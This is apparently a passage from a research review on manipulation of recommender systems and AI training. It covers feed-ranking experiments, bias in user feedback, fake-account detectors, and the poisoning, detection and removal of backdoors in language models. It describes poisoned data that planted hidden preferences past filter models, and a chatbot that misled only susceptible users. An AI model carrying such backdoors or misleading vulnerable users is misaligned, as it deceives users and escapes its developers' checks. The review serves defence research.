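| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with most recent tweets |
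|---|---|
| The author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| The author was hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| The reader felt better about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| The reader wanted to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| The reader wanted to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, the ranking matched users' stated preferences slightly better than ordering by recency. It did worse on political tweets, choosing much angrier ones. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what they wanted to read about politics.

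Ranking by stated wishes also had a drawback. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person said they wanted more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. With a larger pool of tweets, the method might have found civil posts from opponents that people were happy to read.

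The audit compares two finished feeds, so it can't isolate the effect of engagement data on the ranking. The algorithm also partly shapes the most-recent feed, because people often follow accounts it has shown them.

### Randomised experiments on feeds

A field experiment later that year measured this influence on whom people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 US users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random, so some users had to switch and others kept their existing feed.

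Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on current issues. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). Neither their party loyalty nor their hostility to the other party changed measurably.

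Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the 3,759 people who had started with it. This group was three times as large, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. So the algorithm had changed what people chose to follow, and a ranking that learns from those choices would treat them as ordinary preferences.

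The same mechanism may explain why a large 2020 experiment found no political effect when Facebook and Instagram users switched to a chronological feed. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from the majority who kept the default. Random assignment makes comparisons within each group fair but doesn't remove differences between the groups.

It also doesn't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, which made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so engagement may have produced the tilt. The owner's choices could also have contributed, and nobody outside the company could vary one factor while holding the other fixed.

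Researchers can better identify the cause by changing the ranking rule themselves. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter volunteers' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 volunteers to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, and others added news or posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

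On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and the alternatives had no measurable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

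The effect on polarisation could be due to chance. It passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the researchers tested ten main outcomes, and even if the extension had no effect, at least one of ten independent tests would pass about 40% of the time. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a reduction of 2.1 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones.

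### Who gives feedback

Only about one Meta AI reply in 1,000 receives a heart, and hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. If companionship made up 2% of a chatbot's replies and users there gave hearts ten times as often as elsewhere, those conversations would supply about 17% of all hearts. Training on hearts would then give them more than eight times the influence that their share of replies would.

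A company could correct for this by giving each heart less weight in subjects where hearts are common, much as search engines can adjust clicks for a result's position on the page. But that would not help if the few people who give hearts within a subject want something different from everyone else.

The design of feedback buttons may make the people who use them even less typical of users as a whole. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback tools in 32 products with generative AI, in a project with the online marketplace eBay. Common problems included tools that were hard to find, unclear wording and little attention to what users gain by responding. People who respond despite these problems may well have stronger feelings than those who don't.

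Hired raters avoid some of these problems but are not typical users either. They follow a company's guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgements may not match what the public wants. In Meta's data, users' heart reactions mostly matched the raters' judgements of helpfulness but conflicted with their judgements of safety, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

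Recruiting a wider range of raters does not solve the problem if a company then averages their scores. Frik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries who rated conversations with 21 language models. The average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

The mix of raters can also change over time. In Claude's feedback data, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk to users' judgement rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the conversations had changed or only which ones people rated. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 ratings concern such conversations and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, the risky conversations rise from 5% to 7% of the ratings, even though their number has not changed.

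The Twitter audit avoided part of this problem by asking each participant about every tweet, including those they would have scrolled past without responding. But its participants were volunteers willing to install a browser extension. About 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%.

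## Trials of defences

A defence can look effective in a trial if the attacker doesn't know about it and so can't adapt, the data contains an unrealistically high share of fake accounts, or the results leave out harm to honest users. Few of the trials below avoid all three problems.

Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 honest ones, or about eleven honest accounts for each fake. If 10% of the accounts were fake, the same detector would flag ten fakes for each honest account.

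A second check on the flagged accounts can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 810 fakes and about 100 honest accounts flagged. In practice the mistakes may overlap, because both checks can flag a person with unusual tastes.

### Detecting fake profiles

Huang and colleagues tested their optimised attack against a two-stage detector. In the first stage, a classifier picks out suspicious accounts, using measures such as how far a user's ratings stray from each item's average. The second stage looks for items that many of these accounts gave the top rating, and clears the accounts that did not give those items the top rating.

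On MovieLens-100K, the detector missed at most 6% of the fake users from three older attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of honest users. Against the optimised attack, it missed roughly 30% of fake users and wrongly flagged about 13% of honest ones. With nine fake users and 943 honest ones, it caught about six of the fakes and wrongly flagged 120 honest users.

With 5% fake accounts, the detector still cut the share of users who saw a randomly chosen target film from 1.51% to 0.67%, compared with 0.25% without an attack. But the test favoured the defender, because the researchers trained a separate classifier on examples of each attack. The detector also needs star ratings, so they could not use it on the Last.fm listening data.

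*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) points out that honest users lose personalised recommendations when a false alarm leads a service to remove them from its data.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *RecAD*, built a common benchmark because earlier studies had used different data and settings. They ran six detectors against five attacks:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Honest users wrongly flagged |
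|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | 90–91% | 5–6% |
| CoDetector | 84–86% | 12–14% |
| DegreeSAD | 63% | 16% |
| FAP | 18–97% | 0–70% |
| PCASelectUser | 0–6% | 1–2% |
| SemiSAD | 0% | 0% |

BayesDetector, CoDetector and DegreeSAD learn from labelled examples of fake accounts. The published figures imply that about 39% of the accounts in their tests were fake, compared with about 5% in the tests of FAP and PCASelectUser, so the comparison is less uniform than intended. If 0.1% of accounts were fake, BayesDetector would flag about 60 honest accounts for each fake one. Some of FAP's results also contradict one another, so its range is unreliable.

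An attacker who reacts to the platform is harder to catch. Five detectors found 26–35% of the fake accounts run by Nguyen and colleagues' language-model agents, compared with 57–92% for three earlier attacks. However, the reported accuracy and precision imply that the detectors also flagged more than half of the honest accounts. Flagging honest accounts more often than fake ones is worse than chance, so these figures need checking.

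Very small attacks leave little to detect. Mao and colleagues tried a detector on a simple attack with five fake accounts. The detector scored 0.55, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

Newer detectors also use information about the items themselves. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first screen accounts with behavioural checks that need little computation, then use a language model to assess whether the items in a suspicious account's history make sense together. They report good results on six attacks and on others that were new to the detector. A fake account that copies a real person's history might still pass.

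Most of this evidence comes from fakes that researchers made and labelled themselves. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, found that detection methods rarely deal with the real, unlabelled data that platforms have.

### Training recommenders to resist fakes

A platform can also reduce the influence of suspicious accounts without removing them. *LoRec* (2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraudster, then gives suspects less weight in training. An honest user flagged by mistake therefore loses some influence rather than all of it.

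Adversarial training does not try to identify fakes. It trains the recommender to work well even after a small, harmful change to its learned numbers, by minimising

L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

Here L is the training loss, Θ is the set of learned parameters, Δ is the small change that raises the loss most, and λ sets the weight of the second term. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) found that attacks mostly affected users whose records the model already fitted closely, so its method, VAT, allows larger changes for those users.

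The next table shows the share of users who had a target item in their top 50 recommendations when 1% of accounts were fake. The data came from 31,668 Yelp users, none of whom saw a target item without an attack.

| Defence | Random profiles | Bandwagon attack | Strongest optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 1.29% | 1.76% |
| Removing links that look like noise | 0.06% | 1.61% | 5.97% |
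| GraphRfi (fraud detection) | 0.43% | 0.96% | 1.60% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.29% | 1.05% | 1.14% |
| VAT | 0.08% | 0.69% | 0.93% |

Noise removal worked best against random profiles but more than tripled the effect of the strongest attack, so testing only simple attacks would have been misleading. VAT reduced the strongest attack's reach from about 560 users to 290. It did not reduce accuracy on clean data, and in some tests accuracy improved. VAT also remained effective against one attack adapted to it, but the researchers could not adapt the strongest attack in the same way.

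Limits on new accounts make fake accounts harder to use. Wang, Ye and colleagues mention that real platforms tie accounts to email addresses and phones. A service could also count a new account's ratings at a tenth of their normal weight for a month, so that 500 new fakes would count as 50. This would reduce honest newcomers' influence by the same amount, and an attacker could wait out the month or open more accounts, as in the 2017 eBay test.

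### Tracing and filtering training data

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and when the developer collected it. If they include a digital fingerprint of each file, the developer can tell when somebody has changed the content at a listed web address. The developer can also use the records to remove everything from a bad source before the next training run. But the records don't help detect a false post on a genuine forum, because the record of where the post came from is accurate.

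Filters, which examine the content itself, work well on crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained a made-up word. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, and the other was a language model acting as a judge. Both removed all the poison. The word-frequency filter removed none of the clean examples, and the language model removed 6% of them.

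The researchers then made poisoned training data with no visible sign of its purpose. They told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They discarded every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models still tended to name the target when asked, for example, for their favourite country or president.

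A judge model given an exact description of the attack detected less than 6% of the poisoned data. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers after this filtering, and in 60% after another model had reworded every training example, compared with 80% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but rewording worked better on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, where it cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets (from 78% to 24% for Reagan). The main datasets also consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which a dishonest dataset supplier could more plausibly arrange than someone posting comments. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, the same 40% share. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this attack, although it did little against the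 backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

Another kind of filter removes examples that are hard for a model to learn, on the theory that poison is among them. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding half of the training data in this way removed 48% of the poison, no better than discarding half at random. The poison trained the model to refuse certain requests, which was probably not hard to learn because the model could already refuse.

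Deduplication, which removes identical or very similar records, should stop an attacker who repeats one example many times. It is unlikely to catch documents that share only a short trigger, and it did little against the poisoned benchmarks that Wu and colleagues tested.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who builds on someone else's model may have no training data to filter, but can examine the model. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how closely the model's response to each resembles a response to a trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on proprietary models.

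*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

A backdoor triggered by a theme instead of a fixed phrase may be harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

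Another method compares a model's weights with those of clean models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it detected every backdoor but also flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with smaller adjustments than the clean models used to set the alarm threshold. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test. The original false-alarm rate had looked lower because all the clean models had the same kind of training.

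The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which checks each request while the model is in use, had false-alarm rates of 5.2–7.6% on clean models. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would raise at least 520 false alarms for each real one. Tests may also use unusually strong backdoors. *ConfGuard* (2025) poisoned 10% of the training examples in its main experiment, whereas Souly and colleagues needed to poison far less than 0.01% of the pretraining data to implant a backdoor.

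Auditors can also question a model directly. In the *Phantom Transfer* tests, a judge flagged as suspicious every set of answers from models with a planted preference, but also 30% of the sets from a clean model. The method was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data is the simplest remedy, but its results vary. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that this training erased some backdoors, weakened others, left some intact and changed the form of the rest. The paper also cites earlier work in which training on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour may have taught the model to recognise its backdoor trigger better.

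Specialised methods can fail if they change the wrong part of the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two of them, Safe LoRA and Antidote, on a backdoor in the layer that turns words into numbers. Neither removed it reliably, and only one model, Qwen-4B, improved noticeably with both. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a more successful method that trains a model to resist harmful changes to its internal activity. The method improved backdoor removal in the tested models even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

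A good trial of backdoor removal has to show that the method does more than the ordinary forgetting that further training can cause. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors in a model and trains it to ignore known triggers, to see whether unknown ones also stop working. As a control, it trains other models on similar text without triggers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also measures whether removal harms a model's abilities and safety.

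### Checks on feedback

The evidence on protecting feedback is less direct. One option is to cap how many votes each user can cast on a subject. If the 50 false votes for coffee in the earlier example all came from one account, a cap of five would reduce coffee's share of answers after training at β = 0.1 from 72% to about 52.5%. The attacker could restore the full effect with ten accounts, so the cap works only as well as the controls on opening accounts. It also doesn't correct a skew that comes from many people voting once each.

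Showing results in random order to a sample of users can reveal bias that no attacker caused. Suppose the travel site shows its two hotels in random order to 1,000 of its 100,000 visitors. Each hotel is at the top for about 500 people and gets about 50 clicks there, so the site can tell that the Harbour's lead came from its position. However, some visitors see a worse order than they otherwise would. A chatbot company can similarly keep one group of users on a model trained without their votes. Meta made such a comparison and found that training on heart reactions made its chatbot say goodbye too often.

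Before using a reward model, developers can also check it for known biases by having it score pairs of answers that differ mainly in one respect. Shapira and colleagues did this with answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. But a check for sycophancy would not have found the goodbyes, and nobody would have thought to check for them.

Tests before release can catch problems that the reward model's scores do not show, provided they include the users who are affected. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that misled only susceptible users. To catch a chatbot like this, a test would have to simulate such users and report their results separately.

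Many of these defences have been through only offline tests:

| Defence | Where researchers tested it | What platforms or outside tests report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of fake accounts and votes | Mostly offline datasets | Reddit removes spam and cancels false votes; Yelp filters reviews |
| Robust recommender training | Offline datasets | No live use reported in the trials above |
| Account checks and weighting | Live test on eBay | Email and phone checks are in use; eBay gave registered users more weight |
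| Data filtering | Training experiments | Builders of open datasets filter for quality, which is not the same as filtering for poison |
| Backdoor detection and removal | Models that researchers poisoned | Microsoft has published a scanning method |
| Randomised comparisons | A live search engine and Meta AI | Meta reported a comparison of models with different weights on hearts |
| Sycophancy tests before release | Laboratory models | OpenAI promised to add them in 2025 |

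### What EU law will require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops and data poisoning, but only in high-risk systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developer must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. High-risk systems must also have appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison their training data or the pretrained components they use.

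These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The listed areas do not include ordinary shopping and film recommenders. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

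### Detecting bad contributions or restricting who can write

Restrictions on who can post or which sources a system reads can block false content without anyone having to identify it. If only buyers can review a product, a non-buyer cannot post a fake review, however well written. Blocking user-generated sites likewise keeps comments on those sites from reaching a research agent. But detectors have to keep up with attackers who can study them, and the rarer the fraud, the larger the share of their alarms that are false.

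The argument for detecting fraud rather than restricting who can contribute is that open contributions often make a service useful. A new restaurant lacks a long record, and the best account of an obscure fault in a vacuum cleaner may come from a first-time poster. Restrictions shut both out along with the fraudsters. Determined sellers may also get around restrictions by buying their own products or paying real customers.

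The choice between vetting contributors and detecting bad data depends on how many contributors a system needs. A developer can reasonably limit fine-tuning data to suppliers it has checked, because a few thousand good examples may be enough. A restaurant guide needs reviews from thousands of strangers, so detection makes more sense there, especially if the guide gives flagged reviews less weight or checks them again instead of banning the reviewers.

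Evaluators should also count the honest people that restrictions exclude. If a phone-number requirement put off 5% of honest users on the service with a million accounts, the service would lose about 50,000 people, five times as many as the detector wrongly flagged. They would not appear in a list of false alarms because they would never have opened an account.
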